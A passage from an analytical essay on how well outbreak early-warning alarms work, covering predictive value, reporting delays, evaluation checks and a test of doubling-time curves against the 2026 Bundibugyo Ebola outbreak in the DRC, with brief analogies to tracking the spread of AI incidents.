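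Colman and Kao (2025), in *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation*, studied the trade-off between noise and delay in Scottish wastewater data. They used measurements of the coronavirus's genetic material at 121 treatment works between February 2021 and February 2023. The measurements vary widely from sample to sample, partly because one heavily infected person can dominate a sample. Their method fits an exponential curve and, as each sample arrives, tests whether the growth rate has changed. It accepts a change only if doing so improves the curve's fit to the data by more than a set threshold, so the threshold is a standard of evidence, not a growth rate. At a threshold of 8, the data must be about 3,000 times as probable with the change as without it.

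Low thresholds detected growth sooner but gave frequent false alarms, in which the trend soon reversed. High thresholds gave steadier results but tended to detect growth later. Colman and Kao suggest values from 6 to 8 as a compromise. They chose that range using the ten largest sites, then compared wastewater trends at the same sites with hospital admissions. Changes in growth appeared in wastewater two days before admissions on average, and wastewater was earlier at six of the ten sites. Two days is a modest lead, and Colman and Kao caution that the method may sometimes give false alarms or detect a change only after hospitals do.

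### How often an alarm is right

An alarm's sensitivity is the share of true outbreaks it catches, and its specificity is the share of quiet periods that do not trigger it. Positive predictive value, the share of alarms followed by a true outbreak, is the accuracy measure that matters most to the person deciding whether to act on an alarm. This value depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common outbreaks are.

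Suppose an agency monitors many types of AI incident every week. Call each type in each week a category-week, and suppose that spread begins in 1 of every 200. The alarm has 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. In 20,000 category-weeks, the results would be:

| | Spread begins | No spread begins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 995 | 1,075 |
| No alarm | 20 | 18,905 | 18,925 |
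| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Of the 1,075 alarms, 80 are right, or about 7 percent. An agency tracking 50 categories would get nearly three alarms a week, and about ten a year would be right. Even if the rule caught every outbreak, only 9 percent of its alarms would be right, because almost all the alarms come from quiet weeks. For half the alarms to be right at 80 percent sensitivity, specificity would have to be 99.6 percent.

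When outbreaks are rare, most alarms can be false even if sensitivity and specificity are good. Kostoulas and colleagues applied EVI to COVID-19 cases from January 2020 to April 2021 to predict rises of at least 20 percent in average cases from one week to the next. Sensitivity was 82 percent in Italy and 55 percent in New York State, and specificity was 91 and 88 percent, respectively. Such rises were common during the pandemic. If they had occurred in only 1 of 200 periods, the positive predictive value at Italy's sensitivity and specificity would have been about 4 percent, meaning that only about 1 in 25 alarms would have been correct.

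Cerqueira-Silva, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning system using primary health care data*, applied EVI and three versions of a baseline rule to weekly clinic visits for respiratory complaints in Brazil. Hospital admissions surged 119 times between January and July 2023. Depending on the rule, alarms came one to three weeks before 60 to 68 percent of these surges, but only 9 to 12 percent of alarms matched a surge (115 of 1,051 for EVI). Some of the unmatched alarms may have marked real outbreaks too mild to put people in hospital. A stricter EVI threshold cut the number of alarms to 808 and the share of surges caught early from 61 to 47 percent, but still only about 10 percent of alarms matched a surge.

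Requiring two signals to agree can help more. If two alarms as accurate as the one in the example above made errors independently, both would go off in 64 of the 100 true outbreaks and about 50 of the 19,900 quiet weeks, so 56 percent of joint alarms would be right. Pateras, Meletis and colleagues (2023), in *The convergence epidemic volatility index (cEVI) as an alternative early warning tool*, combined EVI with a related index in this way. Requiring both indices made warnings more accurate, while accepting either made them earlier. But both indices used the same case counts, so their errors were hardly independent. Two alarms based on the same news coverage of AI would have the same problem.

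### Lead time and reporting delay

An alarm's apparent lead time depends on the event chosen as the end point. Colman and Kao measured from the wastewater signal to hospital admissions, whereas Alhaffar and colleagues measured from the first alert to the peak in cases. Measured to the peak, a 75th-percentile rule for jaundice in Syria gave 15 weeks' notice, but its sensitivity was only 29 percent, and a long lead time is of little use if the alarm misses most outbreaks.

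Reporting delay uses up lead time. If a count doubles every T days and reports arrive d days late, the current count is larger than the latest reported one by a factor of

2^(d/T)

With doubling every 3 days and a delay of 14 days, the factor is 2^(14/3), or about 25. When an analyst sees 20 new cases a day, the outbreak is already producing about 500 a day. According to *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, confirmed cases in Europe doubled every 3 days on average before restrictions, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days. Across that range, the factor for a 14-day delay falls from about 80 to about 10.

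The alarm rule adds to the reporting delay. If the rule requires two weeks of fast growth and reports take another two weeks to arrive, an outbreak that doubles every 3 days will be about 645 times its original size when the alarm goes off, while one that doubles every 14 days will be only 4 times its original size. Fast outbreaks are therefore the hardest to catch in time, even though they are the easiest to distinguish from noise. Delays in AI incident records can be measured separately, and if they turn out to be several weeks, a rule with a 3-day threshold would be pointless.

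### Detecting spread and predicting its onset

A doubling-time alarm can go off only after incidents have started to grow. Teklehaimanot and colleagues call a system that finds an epidemic once it has begun "early detection", and reserve "early warning" for systems that try to predict one beforehand, for example from rainfall and temperature, which affect the number of mosquitoes. By this definition, a doubling-time alarm is early detection. It uses no information about why spread starts, so it cannot predict that a jailbreak nobody has posted yet will catch on next week. CDC's *Rt* cautions that transmission estimates have a related limit, because today's cases come from infections days or weeks ago.

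Even well-calibrated baseline thresholds tend to mark the start of an epidemic rather than the period before it. *Global region-specific influenza early warning by establishing an epidemic intensity threshold system* (Guan, Gao et al., 2026) derived thresholds from past seasons for regions around the world. It compared the week the epidemic began with the first week the share of tests positive for influenza exceeded the threshold. The average difference was 0.11 weeks, or less than a day, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some agreement was inevitable because the same statistical method set both the threshold and the starting week.

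Detection can still be early enough if most of the harm lies ahead and people can act before it happens. Suppose the total number of cases in an outbreak doubles ten times, from 1 to 1,024, and then stops growing. The alarm rule requires 16 recorded cases, and reports arrive 14 days late.

| Doubling time | Day of the 16th case | Day of the alarm | Total cases by then | Days until the outbreak stops |
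|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12 | 26 | about 406 | 4 |
| 14 days | 56 | 70 | 32 | 70 |

In the fast outbreak, 60 percent of cases are still to come when the alarm goes off, but only a response that works within four days could prevent any of them. In the slow one, 97 percent are still to come, and a response has ten weeks to take effect. Gaubert and colleagues estimated that public health measures in Paris took 10 to 14 days to affect ambulance dispatches. The Ethiopian epidemics were slow enough that a response taking two weeks to work could still have prevented many cases.

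For a shared jailbreak, the comparable response might be a change to the model's safeguards. If the developer can make that change in a day, an alarm halfway through the spread could still prevent most of the harm. If the change takes a month and users lose interest in the trick after two weeks, the same alarm would come too late, even if it were accurate.

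## How epidemic surveillance tests an alarm

Premise 3 is that doubling-time alarms also work on data their designers never used. In-sample fit, which is how well a rule does on the data analysts used to choose it, is no evidence of that. The reconstructed warning dates of the Paris emergency-call alarm, for example, are in-sample. Retrospective prediction is better evidence, because it tests the rule on past data that the analysts didn't use to choose it. Prospective performance, on data that did not yet exist when they finalized the rule, is better still.

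Google Flu Trends did well on the first two kinds of test and failed the third. The service, launched in 2008, used search queries to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its engineers tried about 50 million queries and kept the 45 that together best matched the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007. The model also closely tracked the 2007–08 season, which they had held back for testing. In live use, it badly underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009. Google revised the model, but at the peak of the 2012–13 season its estimate was about twice the CDC's.

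In 2014 the political scientist David Lazer and three co-authors reported in *Science* that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Projecting forward from the CDC's figures would have been more accurate, even though those figures were weeks old. Lazer and his co-authors suspected that changes to Google's search engine had altered what people typed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Testing them on a single held-back season had not been enough to show that the link between searches and illness could change.

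### Eight checks and the errors they catch

The CDC has published advice on evaluating surveillance since 1988. German, Lee and colleagues wrote the 2001 edition, *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*. They list nine attributes to assess, including sensitivity, timeliness and simplicity, and warn that improving one can worsen another. In 2004, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues added advice on outbreak alarms in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*. They wrote that nobody had yet established how useful surveillance systems were for detecting outbreaks early.

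Their advice and the practice of epidemic forecasters together give eight checks.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Fix the outbreak definition and reference standard in advance | Counting whatever happened after an alarm as a success |
| Replay the data as they stood on each past date | Using reports that had not yet arrived |
| Predict from successive early windows and score against what followed | Showing only the moment at which the rule worked |
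| Compare with a naive rule | Taking credit for what a simpler method would have achieved |
| Insert simulated outbreaks into real baselines | Judging sensitivity from a handful of real outbreaks |
| Test in another place or season | Fitting the quirks of one dataset |
| Run the alarm live without acting on it | Hindsight, and responses that change the outcome |
| Judge whether it improved decisions | Mistaking an accurate alarm for a useful one |

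### Deciding what counts as an outbreak

Buehler and colleagues say that an unusual count can justify an investigation but is not enough to define an outbreak. In practice, officials decide whether there is an outbreak, taking into account how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether they can do anything about it. An evaluator who defines outbreaks with a second statistical threshold will mostly learn whether the alarm agrees with that threshold.

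Measuring sensitivity also requires a reference standard, an independent record of outbreaks that includes the ones the alarm missed. If no complete record exists, evaluators can compare two incomplete ones, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose an alarm catches 40 outbreaks, doctors report 30 by phone, and 20 are on both lists. The alarm caught 20 of the 30 outbreaks that doctors reported, so if the two sources are independent, its sensitivity is about two-thirds and there were about 60 outbreaks in all. If doctors tend to report the same large outbreaks that set off the alarm, the true sensitivity is lower.

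The evaluator must also decide how early an alarm can come and still count. *DESA* (Joshy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents software that uses school absences to detect the start of a flu epidemic. The reference date is the day of the first laboratory-confirmed case that falls within seven days of the previous one. An alert counts as true if it comes in the 14 days before that date and false if it comes earlier. A school year with a true alert and n false ones gets a false-alarm score of n/(n + 1), so three false alerts give 0.75. A year with no true alert scores 1. With a 21-day window, some of those false alerts would have counted as true. Either window is defensible, but an evaluator who picks one after seeing the alerts can make almost any rule look better.

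### Replaying the past

In the invented town, the growth rule went off in week 2 of the outbreak, but that test used the final counts. If reports always arrive as slowly as they did in week 5, the newest weekly count looks 27 percent lower than the one before it, even when cases are growing by half each week. Cases would have to almost triple in a week to set off the rule, so in real time it would never have gone off during the outbreak.

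An evaluator can discover this problem by replaying data vintages, which are copies of the dataset as it stood on past dates. The replay would also show how well nowcasting corrects the problem, or how much lead time the office loses if it ignores the latest week. Someone must have saved the old copies, though, because a database that overwrites its records leaves only the final version. Testing on that version will make any rule that depends on recent counts look better than it is.

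Forecasters have a standard way of scoring predictions against later data. They hide a season's data after week k, predict it from weeks 1 to k, compare the prediction with what happened, and repeat with one more week of data. Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts*, did this for the 2013–14 flu season in ten US regions, using six versions of a simulation model. They used six measures of error to score predictions of eight features of the epidemic, such as the week of the peak and the first sharp rise.

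No version was best at everything. The ranking depended on the error measure, even for a single feature, and a version that led early in the season could fall behind later. A claim that a method "predicted the epidemic" is therefore incomplete without the feature, the date of the prediction and the error measure. For a growth alarm, the most relevant feature is probably the first sharp rise. The 2026 Ebola outbreak allows the same kind of check on doubling-time curves.

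A score also needs a baseline. Lazer and his co-authors used the CDC's old figures as a naive forecast, and Teklehaimanot and colleagues used alerts on random weeks, which the log-slope rule for malaria barely beat. Buehler and colleagues recommend comparing an alarm directly with the ways officials already find outbreaks. For example, a health department that learns of many outbreaks by telephone could log the calls and see which outbreaks the alarm would have found sooner.

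### Inserting outbreaks into real data

Real outbreaks are often too rare for a good estimate of sensitivity. Buehler and colleagues suggest adding simulated outbreaks to historical counts, so that the background is real and the evaluator knows exactly when each outbreak began.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *How to select a proper early warning threshold*, used this method on China's national alert system. For common diseases, the system takes the same calendar week and the two weeks on either side of it in each of the previous five years, which gives 25 past counts. If this week's count exceeds a chosen percentile of those 25, the system sends a text message to local officials, who have 12 hours to check the signal and report back. The national recommendation for the six diseases in the study was the 80th percentile. Wang and colleagues looked for better thresholds for Songjiang,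 a district of Shanghai, in three steps:

1. For each disease, they tried 12 percentiles, from the 40th to the 95th, on data from 2014. They chose the one whose signals agreed best with a reference rule, which was a count more than two standard deviations above the mean of the previous five years.
2. They took one real, confirmed outbreak of each disease and multiplied its daily cases by 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.
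3. They added each version to the 2015 data on the first day of every month. Six diseases, four sizes and twelve months made 288 outbreaks.

Both the local and the national thresholds detected almost all the outbreaks, but the local ones were usually faster. For chickenpox, they detected the smallest outbreaks two days sooner and the largest half a day sooner. They also gave more false alarms, as expected, because four of the local thresholds were lower than the national one and none was higher. For mumps and scarlet fever, the procedure gave the 80th percentile again.

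The 2015 test is a fairly good example of retrospective prediction, since the background was real and the thresholds came from earlier data. But the 288 outbreaks are copies of only six curves, in one district and one year, so they provide much less evidence than 288 independent outbreaks would. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they varied only the size of the outbreaks, and incubation periods and background counts may matter too.

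The choice of thresholds in the first step is weaker. The "gold standard" there was another statistical rule, which is what Buehler and colleagues warn against. For chickenpox, only one week in 2014 exceeded that rule's limit. The 75th percentile caught that week and the 80th did not, so the choice of threshold depended on one week. The threshold chosen for rubella was the 45th percentile, which more than half of past weeks exceed. It flagged half of the weeks that exceeded the gold standard and 39 percent of the others.

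### New places, live trials and decisions

A threshold can pass all these tests and still depend on local conditions. Colman and Kao, for example, used the same ten sites to choose and test their thresholds for Scottish wastewater. Data from another country, or from later years, would be a harder test. According to Buehler and colleagues, an alarm's performance varies with the size of the population, the stability of the background, reporting delays and the way the disease spreads. An outbreak that starts with one large exposure is easier to detect than one of the same size that spreads slowly from person to person.

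Their main concern was bioterrorism, which is too rare to test an alarm on, so they propose using ordinary outbreaks such as seasonal flu, norovirus or food poisoning as stand-ins. These are more useful for rejecting an alarm than for approving it, because there is little reason to trust an alarm with anthrax if it misses ordinary outbreaks, and an alarm that catches them could still miss anthrax.

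In a silent trial, evaluators run the fixed rule on incoming data and record every signal with its date, but officials do not see the signals. This rules out hindsight and prevents a correct alarm from looking false because officials responded to it and stopped the outbreak. Silent trials are slow because a precise estimate of sensitivity requires many outbreaks. If an alarm catches 8 of the first 10, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity still runs from about 49 to 94 percent. Silent trials can also be hard to justify once the alarm seems to work, since evaluators would be withholding warnings that might save lives.

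Even an alarm that passes a silent trial may not be worth having. Buehler and colleagues call a system useful if it contributes to early detection that leads to an effective intervention. They divide the time from exposure to intervention into stages, including the first symptoms, the visit to a doctor, data processing, the automated alert and the start of an investigation. A rule that triggers the alert three days earlier achieves nothing if the investigation still starts on the same day. Buehler and colleagues also recommend that evaluators record how much staff time each alarm took, whether it worried people needlessly, and whether officials missed a real outbreak because false alarms had made them complacent. More than twenty years later, experts convened by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, were still suggesting that the government evaluate whether its surveillance methods were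 cost-effective.

### A warning before growth begins

Some epidemiologists hope for a warning before cases start to rise, which a doubling-time alarm cannot give. This warning would rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover slowly from small disturbances. For an infectious disease, the tipping point is a reproduction number R of 1. Below it, an imported case starts a chain of infections that dies out, and the average chain contains 1/(1 − R) cases, or 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. Longer chains make case counts vary more and make each count more like the previous one. Analysts therefore look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the correlation between successive counts).

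These indicators differ from doubling time, so their failures are not direct evidence against a growth alarm. But they have the same purpose, and researchers have tested them with several of the checks above.

*Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* (Southall, Brett and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple model in which variance is proportional to 1/(1 − R)², so it grows 25-fold as the reproduction number R rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The review lists 23 studies, 15 of which used only simulated data. Most of the studies found at least one indicator that changed before the transition, and a few reported rising indicators in real COVID-19 data. Southall and her co-authors favour the approach but say researchers should validate detection methods on simulated and historical data before relying on them in real time.

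Even in simulations, results depend on which quiet periods the evaluator chooses. In *How early can an upcoming critical transition be detected?*, Southall, Tildesley and Dyson compared several detection rules on 1,500 simulated series. The disease reached elimination in 500 of them, stayed level in another 500, and declined at first but levelled off just short of elimination in the rest. One rule gave false detections in nearly all the series that levelled off. Another had the best overall score, but mainly because it detected the transition after it had happened. Its score fell sharply when the researchers used only the data from before the transition. Requiring several consecutive signals generally reduced false alarms but shortened the lead time.

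### The second COVID-19 wave

Europe's second COVID-19 wave was a natural test on real data. In *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) studied 27 countries between March and October 2020. For each country, they calculated ten indicators from the date when R was lowest after the first wave to the date when it peaked after passing 1, and tested whether each indicator had risen or fallen more than chance would explain. In theory, nine of the ten should have risen.

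Of 270 possible results across all countries and indicators, 22 were significant rises and 61 were significant falls. No country had more than three rising indicators, and 11 had none. If anything, the test favored the indicators, because it included days after R had passed 1.

Dablander and colleagues then used simulations to find out why. When they held R at 0.5 for 200 days after a first wave and then raised it slowly, variance and autocorrelation increased before the second wave, as the theory predicts. But when R began to rise again soon after the first wave, cases were still falling, and this decline masked the signal. In the real data, R took a median of 42 days to rise from its lowest point to its next peak.

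The simulations also showed why a good statistical score may not make a usable alarm. Under realistic conditions, variance fell whether or not a second wave was coming, but it fell less if one was. Someone comparing both kinds of simulation could tell them apart quite well. But a health official has only one series, and the usual test looks for a rise in variance, so it almost never gave a warning.

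Dablander and colleagues do not reject the theory, which one of them, John Drake, had helped to develop. They say the indicators may still work if conditions change slowly compared with the time an epidemic takes to settle. They add that estimating R and forecasting when it will pass 1 might take as little effort and be more reliable. That method also has limits, since in several countries R passed 1 and then fell again without a wave.

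### Peaks in England

Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, obtained better results with a different target. They tried to anticipate peaks, where R falls below 1, as well as new waves. Their data were daily cases in 315 local areas of England from June 2020 to December 2021. They subtracted the regional average from each area's cases, then calculated the variance over the last seven days. They counted a signal when this variance was more than two standard deviations from its long-run mean for three consecutive days.

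More than 86 percent of areas gave a signal before the Christmas 2020 peak. A related measure, the variance between areas within a region, gave a signal before all 21 regional peaks examined, three in each of seven regions. For the Christmas peak, the regional signals came 4 to 23 days ahead. But apparently no area or region gave a signal before the turning point around March 2021, when cases were settling at a low level. In simulations where a disease re-emerged, only 15 percent of runs gave a signal before the tipping point.

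The Christmas result is less impressive than it sounds, because every wave eventually peaks and so any signal during a wave's growth comes before a peak. Looker and colleagues left out signals from before the end of October because they thought these probably marked the start of the wave, but nobody watching in October could have made that distinction. They also restarted the threshold after each turning point, using dates estimated from the full series, although they argue that an analyst could do the same in real time once a turning point had clearly passed. They report the share of peaks that had a signal, but not a corresponding rate of false alarms.

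Looker and colleagues acknowledge that a signal does not indicate when the next transition will come or what kind it will be. They recommend using the indicators alongside other models. They think the way the signals spread from the south-east of England might have helped modellers notice the Alpha variant, which probably originated there.

### Other diseases in the data

Surveillance data for a disease usually include some cases of other diseases. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, simulated measles surveillance in a population of 500,000 where other infections also cause fever and a rash. Measles approached its tipping point in 100 of the simulated series, as vaccination fell, but not in another 100. They measured accuracy as the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so an alarm that never goes off scores 0.5.

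With a perfect diagnostic test, the best indicators reached an accuracy of 0.72. Arnold and Ferrari chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the same 200 series used to measure it, so an alarm with thresholds fixed in advance would probably do worse.

Imperfect tests affected the indicators surprisingly little as long as the other infections occurred at a steady average rate, even if they were seven times as common as measles, because a steady error raises the whole count. The indicators performed worse when the other disease had large outbreaks of its own, as rubella does, because errors that come in waves look like an epidemic. With a test that was 90 percent sensitive and 90 percent specific, and rubella-like outbreaks that averaged seven times the incidence of measles, the indicators could hardly distinguish the two sets of series.

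Arnold and Ferrari conclude that officials do not always have to wait for better tests before using such an alarm. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, measles is an estimated 20 times as common as rubella, so using a cheap, less accurate test might do little harm. In Guinea-Bissau, where rubella is about nine times as common as measles, a rubella outbreak could set off the same alarm even if no measles epidemic were approaching.

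## The 2026 Ebola outbreak as a test of doubling-time curves

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Ebola in Ituri, a province in its north-east. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most large Ebola epidemics, and there was no licensed vaccine against it. The outbreak can test premise 3, although officials did not need an alarm to find it. Researchers computed doubling times and fitted growth curves to its first two months, so anyone can now compare those curves with the official counts that followed.

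### Two months of situation reports

Mwenebitu and colleagues worked from the daily situation reports of the DRC's public health institute for 14 May to 14 July 2026. In that time confirmed cases rose from 8 to 2,073 and confirmed deaths from 4 to 796. The researchers had 53 of the 61 reports and used 21 to calculate growth rates and fit curves. They acknowledge that they did not choose the 21 by a rule set in advance.

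The table gives their doubling times from late May onwards. The last column shows each increase in the running total divided by the number of days it took.

| Interval ending | Running total | Doubling time of the total (days) | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | 263 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 3 June | 381 | 9.4 | 24 |
| 8 June | 598 | 7.7 | 43 |
| 13 June | 782 | 12.9 | 37 |
| 18 June | 933 | 19.6 | 30 |
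| 23 June | 1,118 | 19.2 | 37 |
| 27 June | 1,274 | 21.2 | 39 |
| 3 July | 1,528 | 22.9 | 42 |
| 8 July | 1,792 | 21.7 | 53 |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 28.6 | 47 |

Between early June and mid-July the doubling time lengthened from under 8 days to almost 29, but new confirmations did not fall. They stayed between about 30 and 53 a day, so the total grew roughly in a straight line, which was enough to lengthen its doubling time. Mwenebitu and colleagues write that proportional growth slowed, but that this does not establish falling incidence. They also do not treat every increase in the total as new cases, because officials sometimes corrected old records.

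If an agency had put an alarm on this total, with the 14-day threshold that Gaubert and colleagues suggested for Paris, the alarm would have been on from the first reports until mid-June, when everyone already knew about the outbreak, and off for the rest of the two months.

### Four curves and four early windows

The researchers fitted four curves to the 21 totals. An exponential curve never slows, and a logistic curve is a symmetrical S. A Gompertz curve is a lopsided S that slows early and then approaches its ceiling gradually. A Richards curve is an S with an extra parameter that controls how lopsided it is. The Gompertz curve fitted best, with a typical error of 34 cases, compared with 56 for the logistic and 128 for the exponential.

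The formula for the Gompertz curve is

C(t) = K exp(−b e^(−ct))

where C is the running total, K is its ceiling, and b and c set the shape. The total's growth rate is then bc e^(−ct), which shrinks by the same percentage every day. The fitted c was 0.034, so the growth rate halves, and the doubling time doubles, about every 20 days. Anyone who uses this curve to forecast is assuming that the epidemic will keep slowing at that pace. Daily cases on a Gompertz curve peak when the total reaches K/e, or 37 percent of the ceiling. The fitted ceiling was 3,512, which puts the peak at about 1,290 cases, a total the DRC passed in late June. The best-fitting curve therefore implied that the worst was already over.

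To test how such a curve would have performed in real time, Mwenebitu and colleagues refitted it to four early windows of data. They used each fit to predict the total for 14 July, which was 2,073.

| Window ends | Days ahead | Predicted total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 22 | 1,514 | −27.0% |
| 27 June | 17 | 1,620 | −21.9% |
| 3 July | 11 | 1,820 | −12.2% |
| 8 July | 6 | 1,956 | −5.6% |

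All four predictions were too low. The errors shrank partly because the later windows had fewer days left to predict and already included most of the 2,073 cases. The curve did much worse when measured only against the cases still to come. On 8 July the total was 1,792, so the final prediction was for 164 more cases, but there were 281 more.

Extending the latest daily increase in a straight line would have predicted better than the best-fitting curve. This method predicts 1,937 from 27 June (an error of −6.6 percent), 1,994 from 3 July (−3.8 percent) and 2,109 from 8 July (+1.7 percent). The paper's checks could not reveal the curve's worse performance because they included no naive baseline of this kind.

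Mwenebitu and colleagues call this exercise "limited temporal validation". All four checks have the same target, and each window contains all the data in the windows before it. If laboratories had confirmed a backlog of samples just before 14 July, all four predictions would have been too low for the same reason. The checks are therefore closer to one test than to four. Their one strength is that the researchers used each total as officials published it at the time, without later corrections, so the replay resembles one on data vintages.

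The data were also insufficient to determine the outbreak's final size. When the researchers restricted the Richards curve to shapes they considered biologically plausible, its ceiling was 3,486 cases. Without the restriction, the curve fitted the data considerably better, with a typical error of 19 cases, and its ceiling rose above 24,000. Very different ceilings can fit the same two months of data because the early part of an S-shaped curve contains little information about where it will level off.

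### The preprint and the published paper

The team had been more confident in a preprint of the analysis posted in August. They divided the outbreak into three phases, with doubling times of 8.9, 19.5 and 25.1 days, and summarised the change as a 64 percent reduction in the growth rate. They suggested that the slowdown might reflect more treatment centres, wider testing, better contact tracing and other parts of the response.

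The version published in October drops the phases. It still reports that doubling times lengthened, but adds that the data cannot separate the effects of the response from those of changes in testing, late reports, corrections, or differing trends among local outbreaks. It also says that the comparison of the four curves describes only their in-sample fit.

The preprint also fitted the Gompertz curve by a second, Bayesian method. For January 2027, the original method predicted 3,942 cases (95 percent interval 3,519 to 4,668), and the Bayesian method predicted 2,397 (1,948 to 2,839). The two intervals do not overlap, even though both methods fitted the same type of curve to the same outbreak. The published paper leaves out the Bayesian numbers on the grounds that they did not change any conclusion. The gap still shows that such intervals leave out much of the uncertainty, because each one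 assumes that its own model is right.

### The scenarios and the later counts

The published paper has three scenarios for 14 January 2027. Two extend the fitted logistic and Gompertz curves, and the third assumes new cases continue at 47.6 a day, the average for the first two weeks of July.

| Scenario | Cases by 14 January 2027 | 95% range | Official total passed the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
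| Logistic curve | 2,435 | 2,182–2,722 | by 21 July 2026 |
| Gompertz curve | 3,508 | 3,049–4,110 | by 30 July 2026 |
| Constant daily cases | 10,839 | none | between 3 and 17 November 2026 |

The logistic scenario for the next six months failed after a week. *Outbreak Updates* (2026), from the British travellers' service TravelHealthPro, gave a total of 2,536 for 21 July. WHO's bulletin series *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put the total at 3,605 on 30 July, and WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 13* (2026) put it at 4,381 on 9 August, above both ranges. The total was about 7,200 by mid-September, according to *Ebola outbreak in DR Congo grows to 7,200 cases*, a news brief from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The third scenario held until November, when the total rose from 10,668 on the 3rd (WHO) to 11,536 on the 17th (CIDRAP).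 On 2 December WHO counted 12,550 confirmed cases, including 6,209 deaths.

Mwenebitu and colleagues presented these as conditional planning scenarios and called them highly uncertain, so it would be unfair to treat them as failed predictions of the outbreak's size. They left out the August totals because they had fixed the end of their dataset at 14 July. But they named those totals as a future test, and wrote that later counts greatly exceeding the two curves would reinforce the evidence of underprediction. The later counts exceeded the curves by a factor of more than three. They added that a full test should use the complete series of reports rather than a single later total.

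### How the running total obscured the July surge

The constant scenario was too low because daily cases did not stay near 48. According to Infection Control Today's *What Outbreak Metrics Can and Cannot Tell Us* (2026), a trade magazine article, they were about 35 through June and peaked at 127 in late July. The seven-day average in WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026) peaks at just over 90, so 127 was probably one exceptional day. By either figure, daily cases at least doubled between June and the peak.

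The doubling time of the running total barely changed. From 30 June to 14 July the total went from 1,406 to 2,073, and from 14 July to 9 August it went from 2,073 to 4,381:

- 14 × ln 2 / ln(2,073 / 1,406) = 25.0 days
- 26 × ln 2 / ln(4,381 / 2,073) = 24.1 days

New cases averaged 48 a day in the first of these periods and 89 in the second. The growth rate of a running total is roughly the number of new cases per day divided by the total. Daily new cases and the total both nearly doubled, so their ratio stayed the same.

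An attentive analyst could still have noticed the surge, because the doubling time would have kept lengthening if daily cases had held steady. At a constant 47.6 new cases a day, the total on 9 August would have been about 3,310 and the doubling time 38 days. The doubling time instead stayed at 24 days, which meant that daily cases were growing along with the total. But someone watching for the doubling time to fall below a threshold would have seen it stay long and stable throughout the surge.

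Other figures changed sooner. *Day 59 Update*, proseko's blog post based on the national reports, noted that by 14 July new cases had reached a one-day high of 62 and the share of positive tests in Ituri had tripled.

The same calculation can continue to December.

| Period | New cases per day | Doubling time of the total (days) | Source of the final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 July | 47 | 26 | Mwenebitu and colleagues |
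| 14–19 July | 70 | 22 | TravelHealthPro |
| 19–26 July | 120 | 16 | TravelHealthPro |
| 26 July–9 August | 80 | 33 | WHO |
| 9–23 August | 86 | 40 | WHO |
| 23 August–7 September | 78 | 55 | WHO |
| 7 September–3 November | 69 | 87 | WHO |
| 3 November–2 December | 65 | 124 | WHO |

From August to the end of November the doubling time almost quadrupled, which exaggerates the response's success because new cases fell only from 80 a day to 65. In September, Infection Control Today counted the slower doubling as one of four signs of progress. Daily cases had come down from their peak, but the doubling time later lengthened mostly because the cumulative total was larger.

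### Corrections to the records

In one week of the surge, 19 to 26 July, the doubling time did shorten sharply, to 16 days, but much of the drop was an artefact of a data review. CEMAC (2026), the central African economic bloc, dates the review, which harmonised the Ituri and North Kivu databases, to 22 July. To Vima's *Congo Ebola Cases Surpass 3,000 After Data Review* (2026) reports that it added more than 300 cases to the national tally, and that officials did not regard the jump as a sudden spike in infections.

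The running total rose by 839 that week, but *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026), a log of official figures, lists only 567 cases for the same week. The other 272 were presumably older. If the total had included them from the start of the week, the doubling time would have been about 25 days, the same as before.

King and colleagues advise using new cases, which avoids the problem of the growing total, but corrections can still distort the result. The total rose by 664 in the first half of July, or 47 a day, according to WHO, and then by 1,481 in the 15 days to 30 July, or 99 a day. Daily cases were thus doubling about every 14 days, just fast enough to trigger an alarm with a 14-day threshold. Without the 272 older cases that a database merger added to the second figure, the doubling time is about 19 days, too slow to trigger the alarm in the worst month of the outbreak.

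The correction may also have affected WHO's assessment of August. WHO found that cases fell by 3.1 percent between two 21-day periods, from 1,839 to 1,782, but advised caution because of reporting delays and data reconciliation. The August figure equals the increase in the running total over those days, so the July figure probably includes the 272 older cases. If all of them belonged to earlier weeks, cases rose by about 14 percent.

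### Whether doubling time is the most reliable measure

Infection Control Today calls doubling time the most reliable of the available measures because it is simple arithmetic on observed counts and requires no model. The article compares it with the reproduction number R, which, unlike doubling time, requires an interval between successive cases. Nobody seemed to have published that interval for Bundibugyo virus, so the article guessed by using one from a different Ebola virus.

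However, the article's R rose during the surge. It was between 1.25 and 1.32 from mid-June to mid-July, averaged 1.68 in the second half of July, and fell to about 1 in late August. The article computed R from daily increases, so the July correction probably inflated the peak, but R moved in the right direction when the doubling time of the cumulative total did not. The choice between daily and cumulative counts mattered more than whether the measure needed a model.

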